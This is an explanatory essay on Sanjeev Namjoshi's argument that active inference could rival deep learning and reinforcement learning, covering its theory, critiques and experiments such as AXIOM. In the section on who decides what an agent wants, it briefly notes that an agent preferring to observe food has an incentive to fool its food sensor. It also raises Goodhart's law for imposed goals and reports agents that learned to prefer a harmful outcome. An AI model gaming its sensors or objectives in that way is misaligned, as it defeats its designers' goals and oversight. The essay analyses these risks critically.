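# Sanjeev Namjoshi's case for active inference as an alternative to deep learning and reinforcement learning

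## Who Sanjeev Namjoshi is and what he argues

Active inference is a mathematical theory of how an agent perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed it in the 2000s to describe the brain. In his account, an agent infers the probable state of the world from what it senses, and decides what to do by the same kind of inference. Engineers have since begun to build artificial agents using the theory. Sanjeev Namjoshi, a neuroscientist who became a machine learning engineer, wrote a textbook to bring more engineers into the field. He argues that active inference could challenge deep learning and reinforcement learning, the methods behind most current AI.

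Deep learning fits neural networks with many layers to data. A training program measures the error in the network's output, traces it back through the layers and adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to maximise the total reward it expects over time. Developers often combine the two, using a deep network to choose actions or estimate the reward that will follow from them.

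### Career and sources

Namjoshi started in molecular biology and spent three years of graduate school on yeast genetics before switching to neuroscience. He holds a neuroscience PhD from the University of Texas at Austin. As a postdoctoral researcher in Kenneth Kishida's group at Wake Forest, he used reinforcement learning to model human behaviour. In 2018, while writing a grant application, he came across Friston's 2013 paper "Life as we know it". He has said that it inspired him, though he understood none of it. His textbook grew out of the notes he took while reading over the next few years.

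He then worked as a machine learning engineer at VERSES, a company that builds AI software based on active inference, and later moved to Noumenal Labs, a robotics company in Dallas. Noumenal also uses active inference, according to Austin Startups' *Noumenal Labs*, and its first commercial partnership is for an autonomous system to manage vegetation. Both employers stand to gain if the theory succeeds, which may bias his forecast that it will. Namjoshi writes on his website that active inference "may be key to unlocking further progress toward artificial general intelligence".

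Namjoshi makes most of his public case in two interviews and a textbook. Ron Green interviewed him in early 2024 for the podcast Hidden Layers, in *How Active Inference is Bridging Neuroscience and AI with Dr. Sanjeev Namjoshi*. A much longer interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Dr. Sanjeev Namjoshi* (2024), appeared that October and runs for two and three quarter hours. MIT Press published his textbook, *Fundamentals of Active Inference* (2026), in March 2026. It has 644 pages, is written for engineers and leaves out most of the neurobiology. A few pages around page 394 contrast active inference with reinforcement learning. Friston endorsed the book as "an encyclopedic resource", and a weekly reading group was working through it, according to the Active Inference Institute's *June 2026 Newsletter*.

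In the October interview, Namjoshi also favours some regulation of AI, because he distrusts companies' incentives and fears that people will connect autonomous systems to critical equipment before the law covers such uses. He does not want rules strict enough to stop research.

### Free energy, with a rain shower as the example

According to the free energy principle, systems that persist behave as if they minimise a quantity called variational free energy. Namjoshi arrives at it from the everyday observation that living things keep returning to a small set of states. For example, a human body survives only within a narrow band of temperatures, so anyone who checked a living person's temperature at random moments would nearly always find it inside that band. A living thing, or agent, has direct access only to its sensations, not to the state of the world. If it keeps those sensations close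 to what it expects, it will tend to stay in the states it can survive.

He concedes that this is partly a tautology, since a system that failed to do so would no longer exist to be described. His textbook likewise calls the principle a priori, which makes it more like a general principle of mechanics than a hypothesis that one experiment could refute. It applies even to very simple things. On Machine Learning Street Talk, he described an example from Terrence Deacon in which four chemical compounds each turn into the next, and the last back into the first, inside a wall that some of them help to build. When the wall starts to break up, raw materials drift in and repair it, so the system keeps its boundary even though nothing in it has a purpose.

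It is less settled how literally this applies to brains. Namjoshi told Green that the theory is "literally saying that the brain is calculating that quantity", but later in 2024 he said the most anyone could know was that the brain acts "as if" it were. The more cautious wording matches *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), a review of the physics behind the principle and of the field that his planned second book will cover. As Namjoshi told Green, an engineer can leave the question open because a method may work whether or not brains use it.

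The calculation starts from a generative model, a joint probability distribution over hidden states of the world and the observations they cause. The model combines a prior, which gives the probability of each state before any observation, with a likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. Namjoshi explains this with an agent that cannot see the weather and can sense only whether things are wet. His example has no numbers. In a version with made-up ones, the agent gives rain a prior probability of 0.3 and expects wetness with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.2 if it does not.

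Now the agent senses "wet". In the model, the probability of rain and wetness together is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability of wetness without rain is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The total probability of wetness is therefore 0.41. Dividing 0.27 by 0.41 gives the posterior, the probability of rain given the observation, which is 0.66. This is Bayes' theorem, and Namjoshi considers it a complete act of perception, in which the agent senses wetness and perceives rain.

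The same sum gives the surprise, the negative logarithm of the observation's probability under the agent's model. Here it is −ln 0.41, or 0.89 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A dry reading, with probability 0.59, would have a surprise of only 0.53 nats. The term describes a relation between a model and its data, not a feeling. The better a model predicts its observations, the lower its surprise on average.

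With two states the sum takes a moment. With a hundred yes-or-no variables it has about 10³⁰ terms, and no computer can work through them one by one. Namjoshi's remedy is a standard one in machine learning, to turn an intractable sum into an optimisation problem. The agent holds an approximate belief q about the hidden states s, and adjusts it to reduce the variational free energy F for the observation o:

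F = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / P(o, s) ]

Only q and the generative model appear in the formula, so the agent can calculate F without knowing the answer in advance. For the observation "wet" the values are:

| Belief that it is raining | Variational free energy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.30 (the prior, not yet revised) | 1.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.66 (the posterior) | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 1.05 |

Free energy falls as the belief moves from the prior towards the posterior and rises again if the belief overshoots. Its lowest value, 0.89, equals the surprise. This holds in general, because F is the surprise plus a measure of the distance between q and the true posterior, and that distance is never negative. Free energy is therefore an upper bound on surprise. Namjoshi stresses that minimising it yields both the best available belief and an estimate of a surprise that the agent could not compute directly. In realistic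 models q usually has a restricted shape, such as a bell curve, so some distance remains even at the minimum.

The term "variational free energy" misleads many newcomers because physics also has a free energy. The two are mathematically related, but Namjoshi advises engineers to treat variational free energy simply as a loss function, the number that a learning program minimizes.

### Changing the world to fit the model

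In the rain example, perception can lower free energy only to 0.89. At that point the agent has reached the right belief, but the observation is still somewhat improbable. To lower the surprise itself, the agent must act to get a different observation. If it moves under a roof and senses "dry", the surprise drops to 0.53.

Namjoshi used hunger to explain to Hidden Layers what he means by unifying perception and action. To the brain, he says, the body is part of the outside world, and the brain predicts that blood glucose will stay within a certain range. When signals indicate that glucose has fallen, they no longer match the prediction. Correctly inferring that glucose is low doesn't raise it, but eating does, and the signals then match the prediction again. Perception and action both reduce the mismatch between the brain's model and the world, perception by changing the model and action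 by changing the world.

The example works only if one prediction stays fixed. A brain that learned to expect low glucose would also remove its error, and the animal would starve. Namjoshi answers that evolution has fixed the expectations that matter most for survival. Without them, he says, minimising surprise doesn't keep an agent safe. An agent whose model made it surprising to be away from a fire would walk into the flames. The designer of an artificial agent has to supply such expectations, or a process that learns good ones. Active inference papers call them prior preferences. They are a probability distribution over the outcomes the agent expects to receive, and they take the place of a reward. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Bote, 2026) describes specifying them as a key component of the method.

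### The four claims and their hedges

Namjoshi's broadest claim is that one objective covers perception and action. An agent can infer anything it does not know, whether the state of the world, the parameters of its own model or the right thing to do, by minimising free energy, which he calls a "universal loss function". He contrasts this with designs that use separate modules to estimate the state of the world and to choose an action. He also says that a reinforcement learning agent learns a rule that assigns an action to each state, while an active inference agent infers a plan, a whole sequence of actions, from what it knows at the moment.

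Namjoshi's own history of the field complicates the claim that active inference has a single objective. The models of roughly 2003 to 2013 treated action as a reflex, in which a movement corrected any sensation that departed from its expected value. Those models fit the glucose example well, but they could not plan ahead. Models that could plan came around 2015. They use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent moves among a finite set of states that it cannot observe directly. Variational free energy applies to present and past observations, so these agents score each plan with a second quantity, expected free energy. The claim of a single objective therefore depends on how closely the two quantities are related. Namjoshi told Green that this overall account of the brain "isn't a completely accepted view in neuroscience yet" and is one among many.

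Namjoshi also claims that exploration is built into active inference. An agent that avoids surprise may still accept some uncertainty now to learn something that makes later observations more predictable. This is his answer to the puzzle of why such an agent wouldn't seek out the dullest place it can find, and why he himself enjoys magic tricks and loud heavy metal. Expected free energy includes a term for the information a plan should bring, so the agent explores without a separate instruction. It can seek information about the current state of the world, the parameters of its model, or which model to use. Reinforcement learning, he says, relies on "ad hoc temperature parameters", settings that control how randomly an agent picks its actions.

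The interviewer pointed out that reinforcement learning agents also explore, and that Jeff Beck, another researcher in the field, had admitted that active inference resembles one existing kind of reinforcement learning. Namjoshi answered by restating that planning is inference and that curiosity follows from the equation. He gave no example where the difference affected performance. He was tentative about the origins of curiosity. He said exploration was "maybe" an emergent property of basic physiological needs, and he introduced his remarks to Green on humour and surprise as speculation. He added that agents that learn their own preferences can behave very strangely, and that their makers will have to guide them.

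Namjoshi's efficiency claim has the largest practical stakes, and he hedges it the most. He told Hidden Layers that active inference looks likely to be far more efficient than deep learning and to need less computing power. "I would put my bet on active inference in the long term," he said, but immediately added, "We have to prove that it's better than deep learning." When Green asked where the saving would come from, Namjoshi called it an open research question and said he was speculating. He reasoned that deep networks are usually discriminative, meaning that they learn to map an input to a label, while a generative model captures the process that produces the data, including its causes and effects. In his view, an agent that knows cause and effect can skip many steps, just as a person knows, without solving equations of motion, that a thrown ball will land. The agent should therefore need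 less data, and so less computation.

Two steps in this argument are weak. Green replied by describing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, a deep learning system that produced plausible reflections and moving liquids although nobody had programmed them in. Generative modelling is clearly not confined to active inference. A joint distribution also does not determine what causes what. In the rain example, 0.27 is the probability of rain times that of wetness given rain, but it is also the probability of wetness times that of rain given wetness. The numbers are equally consistent with wetness causing rain, so the person who builds the model has to supply the knowledge that rain causes wetness.

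Evolution also complicates the comparison with people. Namjoshi described what it has stored in an animal's DNA as the "compression of billions of years of supervised training". If so, a child learns quickly partly because so much learning has already taken place, and an engineer must either build that knowledge into a system or train the system to acquire it. An agent that needs less data may also still need a lot of computation. With four possible actions, an agent that looks ten steps ahead has 1,048,576 plans to compare. Namjoshi accepts that this rapid growth in the number of plans is as much a problem for active inference as for reinforcement learning, and says that an efficient agent must consider only a small fraction of them.

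Finally, he values active inference because its models are explicit. In the simpler agents, a designer names the variables, states how they affect one another and writes down what the agent should prefer. This lets people add human knowledge and control what the agent pursues, and Namjoshi expects agents to remain controllable even as they grow more general. The drawback is that someone has to specify all of this. His interviewer at Machine Learning Street Talk compared it to symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote the concepts in by hand.

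Namjoshi agreed that building models by hand is only a stage. A true active inference agent, as he calls it, would learn its own variables, connections and goals, which is called structure learning. He considers it an open question how such agents would behave, and he grants that engineers may discover how much their models oversimplify only when they use them in the real world. The advantage of an explicit model is therefore best supported for small models that people write themselves. An agent that invents its own categories might produce ones that its makers struggle to understand.

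Namjoshi regards active inference and deep learning as compatible and tells engineers to choose the right tool for the job. He notes that early attempts to scale up active inference used neural networks for amortised inference, in which a network learns to produce the approximate belief directly from the observation, so the agent doesn't have to run a new optimisation each time. Hybrids make the efficiency claim harder to test, since any gain or loss in efficiency may come from the network, from the active inference around it or from how the two are combined.

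In October 2024, the interviewer suggested that active inference might be near its ImageNet moment, the point in the early 2010s when a deep network's win in an image recognition contest turned most of the discipline towards deep learning. Namjoshi instead compared it to deep learning around 2006, when there were promising ideas and papers but rapid growth had not yet begun. He said that researchers had written many of the early models for simple behavioural experiments, and that the available software was mainly pymdp, a library for models with discrete states, and a few related packages such as RxInfer. Some papers had compared active inference with reinforcement learning and with standard methods in robotics, and he judged the results comparable. He said the field needed more people and that he had written the book to bring them in.

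## Theory: how far active inference differs from reward maximisation

On Machine Learning Street Talk, Namjoshi said that active inference agents, unlike reinforcement learning agents, infer plans instead of learning a mapping from states to actions, and are curious without "ad hoc temperature parameters". Both are real features of active inference, but reinforcement learning can produce the same behaviour, as the simple example of a maze with two arms shows.

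### How an agent scores a plan

Most planning agents in active inference use a POMDP. To build one, a designer lists the hidden states, sets the probability of each observation in each state, and specifies how each action changes the state. The agent keeps a belief about the state and updates it after each observation. To score a plan π, it averages over the observations it expects in future. The plan's expected free energy, G, is:

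G(π) = −E[ln Q(s|o,π) − ln Q(s|π)] − E[ln P(o|C)]

Here s is the hidden state, o is a future observation, Q stands for the agent's beliefs and C for its preferences. E is an average over the states and observations that the agent expects under the plan. The first average, the plan's epistemic value, compares the agent's beliefs before and after an observation, and so measures how much the agent expects to learn. The second, the pragmatic value, is high when the agent expects the plan to lead to outcomes that have a high probability under its prior preferences. Both have a minus sign, so the best plan has the lowest G. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) includes a further term for how much the agent expects to learn about the parameters of its own model.

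Suppose that one arm of the maze holds food and the other gives a shock, with even odds. A cue elsewhere in the maze reveals which is which. The agent can wait, look at the cue or enter an arm, but it cannot leave an arm once inside and keeps receiving whatever it found there. Its designer gives it prior preferences of 0.50 for food, 0.49 for nothing and 0.01 for a shock. It does not care which arm the cue points to. Looking one step ahead, it gets these scores, in nats:

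| Next move | Pragmatic cost | Expected information | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Look at the cue | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Enter an arm | 2.65 | 0.69 | 1.96 |

Waiting has a pragmatic value of ln 0.49, or −0.71. Looking at the cue has the same pragmatic value, since it also brings neither food nor a shock. The two moves differ only in the information term, because the cue tells the agent which of two equally likely possibilities is true, and this is worth ln 2, or 0.69. Entering an arm is just as informative, but the risk of a shock makes it a poor choice.

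After the agent has seen the cue, it has nothing more to learn. Entering the arm with the food now scores 0.69 and waiting scores 0.71, so the agent goes to eat. It explored first and then collected the food, without making any random choices, so Namjoshi's account of curiosity is correct for this example.

### A reward maximiser also checks the cue

If rewards of +1 for food, −1 for a shock and 0 for nothing replace the preferences, an agent that looks one step ahead and cares only about reward is indifferent, because every move is worth 0 on average. An agent that looks two steps ahead visits the cue first, even though its objective has no term for information. It can expect 1 if it checks the cue and then enters the arm with the food, but 0 if it gambles on an arm. The result doesn't depend on the new numbers. With the logarithms of the original preferences as rewards, checking first still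 beats waiting twice, by 0.02.

The reward maximiser succeeds because it plans over its beliefs. Its policy is to look at the cue and then enter whichever arm the cue indicates. This policy maps beliefs to actions, and no fixed sequence of actions can express it, since "cue, then left" and "cue, then right" each find the food only half the time. So in this case the mapping is more flexible than the plan Namjoshi contrasts it with. An agent that scores fixed plans can still choose the correct arm if it plans again after seeing the cue. But without the epistemic term it has no reason to look at the cue, because none of its plans takes account of how it will use what it learns from it.

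*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) generalises this observation. Wei worked at VERSES and thanked Namjoshi, among others, for feedback on the paper. He compared three agents. The first is the Bayes-optimal reward maximiser, which plans over its beliefs as in the maze. The second also maximises reward but plans as if it will learn nothing from later observations. The third plans in the same limited way but minimises expected free energy, which includes the information term. Wei proved upper limits on how far the second and third can fall short of the first, and the limit is lower for the third. He concluded that expected free energy approximates the optimal reinforcement learning policy. He also showed that a mapping from beliefs to actions can achieve the same expected free energy as the best fixed plan, so the choice between plans and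 mappings is less fundamental than it looks.

The proof supports a weaker claim about performance than the conclusion suggests. Lowering the limit on the worst case does not show that an agent does better in any particular task. With a planning horizon of about 100 steps and a maximum reward of 1, the information term removes only about 1% of the part of the limit that comes from ignoring future observations. Wei describes his limits as conservative. His proof also assumes that every action provides at least 2 nats of information, so it does not cover the maze, where the cue provides only 0.69. The proof is useful because it explains that the epistemic term helps by making up for a shortcut in planning.

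In an earlier paper, *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, including Friston, examine when active inference maximises reward. They convert a reward R into a preference by making each state's preferred probability proportional to exp(βR), where β sets how strongly the agent prefers the most rewarding states. As β grows without limit, the agent prefers only those states, and the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. Information and flexibility then only break ties between equally rewarding plans.

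Even there, the standard method of choosing actions is optimal only for a horizon of one step. It averages over all the plans that begin with a given action, including ones the agent would later have no reason to follow. A newer method, sophisticated inference, works backwards from the last decision and assumes that the agent will choose well at every later point. This procedure, backward induction, has long been a basic tool of reward maximisation. Da Costa and colleagues proved that sophisticated inference maximises reward over any finite horizon if the agent knows how its actions change the world, infers the state exactly and has the extreme preferences described above. The method keeps the information term even though its plans already allow for what the agent will learn. Wei points out that such an agent might collect more information than its task needs.

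A branch of reinforcement learning called control as inference also treats planning as inference. Its model contains a yes-or-no variable for whether the agent behaved optimally. The agent assumes that the answer is yes and infers the actions that would explain it. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) explain in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that active inference instead encodes the goal in a biased model, in which the desired observations are likely. Da Costa and colleagues describe another difference. Control as inference, loosely speaking, minimises risk, the gap between predicted and preferred outcomes. Active inference also minimises ambiguity, the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the state. Given a lit route and a dark one that are otherwise equally good, an active inference agent would take the lit one.

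Da Costa and colleagues still see an advantage in building exploration into the objective, since most reinforcement learning agents explore by acting partly at random or by collecting a bonus that a designer has added. But they list many exceptions, including Bayes-adaptive methods, which plan over uncertainty about the environment, and Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one plausible model from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. Namjoshi's contrast holds for simple reinforcement learning but is much weaker for these methods.

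### Does the formula follow from the free energy principle?

Namjoshi says that exploratory behaviour "just emerges out of the expected free energy equation itself". This holds in the maze example, where nobody had to add anything to the equation to produce exploration. Advocates often make the stronger claim that the equation follows from the free energy principle. They argue that an agent which exists by minimising free energy must expect to keep doing so, and must therefore choose the plans with the lowest expected free energy.

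Millidge and colleagues dispute the last step. Variational free energy compares the generative model with the agent's belief after an observation. Extending this comparison to future observations and averaging over them gives what they call the free energy of the future, in which information gain counts against an action. Expected free energy uses the belief before the observation instead, so information gain counts in the action's favour. The two quantities differ by exactly the information gain. In the maze, the free energy of the future for looking at the cue is 0.02 + 0.69, or 0.71. Waiting also scores 0.71, so an agent that minimised this quantity would have no reason to look. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the epistemic term is present because of how expected free energy is defined.

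They also argue that expected free energy lacks the property that justifies minimising variational free energy, which is being an upper bound on surprise. When the agent's inferences are accurate, expected free energy lies below the expected surprise, and minimising it can widen the gap. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) contains the opposite result, that expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprise of a future state. But Friston's result is about the states of a physical system that has settled into a steady pattern, while Millidge and colleagues consider an agent choosing actions in a POMDP.

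Later defences rely on the same physics. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston and colleagues call expected free energy "a fairly universal objective function" for finding the most likely path of a system that acts. Their *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) derives it from a measure of how unlikely each path is, under certain constraints. Wei notes that one such derivation assumes a "precise agent", whose future actions and observations are equally uncertain, and that nobody knows whether real environments meet this condition.

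Papers on active inference write expected free energy in four ways. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024), Champion, Bowman and colleagues tried to derive all four from one definition and found two candidates. The first compares predicted with preferred observations. It yields all four versions, including the split into epistemic and pragmatic value, but nobody has justified it rigorously. The second compares predicted with preferred states. It has a justification but yields only two of the versions, and the epistemic and pragmatic split is not one of them. Mazzaglia and colleagues are less concerned about the differences and hold that the agent's imperative stays the same however one arranges the terms.

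The first definition also restricts an agent's preferences, which must be consistent with its model of how states produce observations. In the earlier rain example, the model gives wetness a probability of 0.9 if it rains and 0.2 if it does not. However likely rain is, the agent can't expect to observe "dry" more than 80% of the time, so a designer cannot consistently give it a preference of 0.95 for "dry".

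An engineer can ignore much of this, because Millidge and colleagues say they are not questioning whether the information term is useful. The criticism does more to weaken Namjoshi's claim that a single objective covers perception and action. Expected free energy does not turn into variational free energy once the observation has arrived, so an agent needs one formula for perceiving and another for planning. Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement that does reduce to variational free energy and keeps the same information term. An agent using it would also favour states in which it is less sure what it will observe. Their proposal would give Namjoshi the single objective he claims, but he would have to change his formula.

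### Temperature and the scale of preferences

Active inference programs do contain a temperature parameter. The usual method gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−γG), where γ is the precision, the inverse of a temperature, which users of the pymdp library can set. An agent that treats the two arms as separate options looks at the cue 56% of the time with γ at 1 and 94% of the time with γ at 4. Namjoshi is right that the method does not need a temperature, but only in the limited sense that an agent will still explore if it always takes the plan with the lowest G, with no randomness.

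A second setting, the scale of the preferences, controls how much the agent explores and is harder to avoid. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change how a reward maximiser behaves, but it does change how an active inference agent behaves, because the agent's preferences become more extreme while its information term stays the same size. Wei shows that multiplying the rewards by a number λ before converting them into preferences divides the relative weight of information by λ.

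Suppose the agent in the maze has learned where the food is, and a nearby screen shows a new coin toss at every step. The coin has nothing to do with the food, but the agent's model includes it. Watching one toss scores 0.71 − 0.69, or 0.02, while eating scores 0.69. The agent chooses the lower score, so it watches the coin instead of eating. Wei calls such an agent "distracted".

Its designer could make food more attractive, with preferences of 0.90 for food, 0.09 for nothing and 0.01 for a shock. Eating then scores 0.11, lower than the coin's 1.71, so the agent eats. But at the start, before the agent knows where the food is, looking at the cue also scores 1.71 and gambling on an arm scores 1.66, so an agent that plans only one step ahead now gambles. An agent that plans two steps ahead with sophisticated inference chooses the cue again. The right preferences therefore depend on the task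 and on how far ahead the agent plans. Da Costa and colleagues count this adjustable balance as a strength of the method, but someone has to tune it, much like the settings Namjoshi criticises in reinforcement learning.

### Who decides what the agent wants

Namjoshi favours the term "preferred or expected states" over "rewards", but the change of terms does little to help a designer specify what an agent should pursue. Da Costa and colleagues note that one can read the logarithm of a prior preference as a reward and vice versa, so every badly chosen reward has an equivalent preference. For instance, an agent that prefers to observe food has as much incentive to fool its food sensor as one rewarded for the sensor's reading. Preferences over hidden states may avoid this problem, but only if the agent infers those states correctly.

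Namjoshi expects designers to stay in control because they can add their own goals to the model. The interviewer questioned this by citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He suggested that an agent might quickly lose its flexibility if people imposed goals on it. Namjoshi replied that no agent can consider every possible path, and that a designer can give some paths a very low probability while leaving the agent free to choose among the rest. His reply explains how to narrow an agent's options, but not how to make sure that the goals are the right ones.

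A low probability also doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid an outcome. The maze agent gives a shock a probability of 0.01, which makes the penalty for a certain shock 4.61 nats. If taking the shock would also reveal which of fifty equally likely possibilities was true, the agent would gain 3.91 nats of information. The net penalty would be 0.69 nats, slightly lower than the 0.71 for waiting, so the agent would choose the shock. Setting the probability to zero would prevent this, but it would also give an infinitely bad score to any plan with any chance of a shock. If every plan carried some chance of one, the agent could not rank them.

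Prior preferences have some practical advantages. Da Costa and colleagues argue that writing them into the model makes an agent's decisions easier to explain. They can also describe a range of acceptable outcomes, such as a band of room temperatures, so the agent has no incentive to push a quantity as high as possible. A careful designer could get the same effect with a reward function that peaks within that band.

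Namjoshi's model for agents that learn what to want is a child's upbringing. To teach an agent how to behave in Italy, he would let it observe, imitate and receive feedback, as Italian children do, until it expects the local behaviour. Designers would take the place of evolution and parents, and the agent would choose its own goals within limits the designers set. His warning that such agents may behave strangely draws on work by Noor Sajid, a co-author of the paper on reward maximisation.

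In much of what active inference papers call reward learning, a designer still chooses the rewards. In the method that Da Costa and colleagues describe, the designer marks certain observations as rewarding, and the agent learns which states produce them. For example, it learns where to find food, but not whether to want it. Specifying preferences would be harder for Namjoshi's "true" active inference agent, whose behaviour he considers an open question. If the agent invents its own variables, nobody can write preferences over them in advance, because a prior preference assigns probabilities to outcomes that the model already represents.

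## Experiments: learning speed, exploration and explicit models

Namjoshi judged in 2024 that active inference had done about as well as reinforcement learning in direct comparisons. An early comparison shows how much such results depend on what each agent knows at the start. In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) tested five agents on a small, three-by-three-square version of FrozenLake, a game from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments for reinforcement learning. The agent crosses a lake to fetch a Frisbee, which lies on one of two squares. The other square has a hole. Reaching the Frisbee scores 100 and falling into the hole scores nothing. Each agent played 500 episodes, and the researchers averaged the scores over 200 repetitions.

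The Q-learning agents keep a running estimate of the reward that follows each action on each square. The Bayesian reinforcement learner holds probabilities for where its actions lead and where the reward is, and explores by Thompson sampling.

| Agent | Frisbee stays in place | Frisbee moves five times |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, random actions phased out | 80.4 | 65.1 |
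| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

The Bayesian learner did as well as active inference while the Frisbee stayed in one place, but fell behind when the researchers swapped the Frisbee and the hole. After the first swap, the reinforcement learning agents took about 40 episodes to recover, while the active inference agent took one. Its model included a variable for which square held the Frisbee, so it could infer from a single fall that the two had changed places. The Bayesian learner had no such variable and needed enough new experience to outweigh all its earlier experience.

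A much simpler agent that tries the other square after every fall would match the winning score. On average, it would fail 0.5 times at the start and once after each of the five swaps, for a total of 5.5 failures in 500 episodes, or a score of 98.9. The test therefore mainly shows the value of telling an agent that the Frisbee has two possible places. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian reinforcement learner with explicit beliefs about the situation might do as well.

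They also removed the rewards. A Q-learning agent then went round in circles and never reached the Frisbee. The Bayesian learner kept exploring and scored 39.9, against 44.0 for active inference, so active inference was not the only method that explored without reward. When the Frisbee carried a reward and the researchers converted rewards into matching preferences, these two agents scored within half a point of each other.

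In another test, agents learned their own preferences from whatever they experienced most. Some kept falling into the hole and came to prefer it, and one went straight there after five episodes. Sajid and colleagues count these agents as successful because they behave consistently. An engineer who wanted the agent to reach the Frisbee would disagree, so Namjoshi's warning about agents that learn their own preferences applies here.

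### How AXIOM learns a game

The active inference agent on the frozen lake started with a nearly complete model of its world, whereas AXIOM, a game-playing agent from Namjoshi's former employer VERSES, has to build most of its model from the pixels on a screen. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (*AXIOM*, 2025) designed it to reach a given level of performance with little interaction, a property called sample efficiency.

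AXIOM first splits the image into objects. It treats each pixel as a colour and a position, and models all the pixels as a handful of coloured blobs. Each blob is a bell curve in several dimensions that represents one object's position, colour and size. AXIOM then sorts the objects into types by colour and shape, so that what it learns about one car applies to every similar car.

To predict movement, AXIOM keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding. Each is a linear rule that gives an object's next state from its current one, and all objects share the library. Another component predicts which motion an object will follow next and whether a reward will come. It bases these predictions on the object's type, position and speed, the agent's action, and the type and distance of the nearest other object. In a game like Pong, AXIOM can learn that a ball close to a paddle switches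 from one straight path to another.

During play, AXIOM adds a new component to its model whenever none of the existing ones explains a new piece of data well enough. Every 500 frames, it also tries merging pairs of similar components in the part of the model that predicts motions and rewards. It keeps a merger if the smaller model predicts at least as well on data that the model itself generates. For example, if AXIOM misses the ball at several points along the bottom of the screen, it first adds a separate component for each miss. After merging, it predicts a penalty anywhere along that edge.

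AXIOM does a limited kind of structure learning. It works out how many objects, types and motions it needs, but its designers decided that the world consists of objects with positions, colours and sizes, and the game supplies the rewards. AXIOM is still some way from Namjoshi's "true" active inference agent.

To choose an action, AXIOM samples 512 plans of 32 steps each and simulates every plan three times. It scores each plan by adding the predicted reward to one tenth of the predicted information gain, and takes the first action of the best plan. It also uses the best tenth of the plans to guide which ones it samples next. Heins and colleagues set the weight on information gain by hand, and the sampling procedure has a temperature, so AXIOM also relies on the kind of settings that Namjoshi criticises.

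### Ten games in 10,000 steps

VERSES also designed the benchmark, Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games that Heins and colleagues generated with the help of a large language model. Several are modelled on arcade classics. The objects are single-colour shapes that move smoothly and seldom interact, as AXIOM's model assumes. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) likewise describes its near-linear motions as the kind found in arcade games. The benchmark therefore favours AXIOM, though its makers openly say they engineered these assumptions.

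They compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement learning agents known for learning quickly. DreamerV3 learns a world model with neural networks and trains its behaviour on experience simulated by that model. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") is model-free, meaning it learns the value of actions without a model for planning. Each agent had 10,000 steps and gained a point for each success and lost one for each failure. The scores are averages over ten runs, and the last row gives the column totals.

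| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |
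| Total | 712 | 15 | 21 | 849 |

The full version of AXIOM beat both BBF and DreamerV3 in six games, tied for the best score in two and came last in Cross and Drive. Heins and colleagues write that it was at least on par in every game, but their own averages contradict this. Its lead was largest in Gold and Hunt, where the other agents had learned almost nothing after 10,000 steps. With 100,000 steps, BBF matched AXIOM's 10,000-step score in Hunt, while DreamerV3 still made no progress there. In Gold, both improved but stayed below AXIOM.

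AXIOM is also small, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), against 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model takes 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3, but planning adds 534 milliseconds with the 512 plans of the main test. In total, AXIOM takes about two and a half times as long per step as DreamerV3 and four times as long as BBF. With 64 plans it takes twice as long as BBF, and Heins and colleagues found no significant loss of performance. They put a full run at about 30 minutes for both AXIOM and BBF, which is hard to reconcile with these timings. The results support Namjoshi's expectation about data, at least in games that suit AXIOM, but are mixed on computing power.

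### What the information term contributes

Heins and colleagues also tested AXIOM with parts switched off. Without the information term, its average score rose in eight of the ten games, although many of the changes were small compared with the variation between runs. They explain that collisions are informative early on, so an agent with this term keeps seeking them out even in games that penalise them.

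A higher score did not always mean that the agent had learned more. In Cross, where the player has to get across a busy road, AXIOM without the information term stopped trying to cross after a few collisions, so it lost only 7 points. With the term, it kept colliding with cars and lost 68. In Bounce, a version of Pong, the term seems to have helped: AXIOM scored 27 with it and 8 without it. Heins and colleagues expect the term to matter more where rewards are hard to find, but they designed Gameworld 10k so that success would not depend on difficult exploration.

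Without the information term, AXIOM uses its learned model to plan for reward alone, which in practice makes it a model-based reinforcement learning agent. This version outscored both DreamerV3 and BBF in nine of the ten games, so most of AXIOM's advantage must come from something other than the exploratory part of expected free energy.

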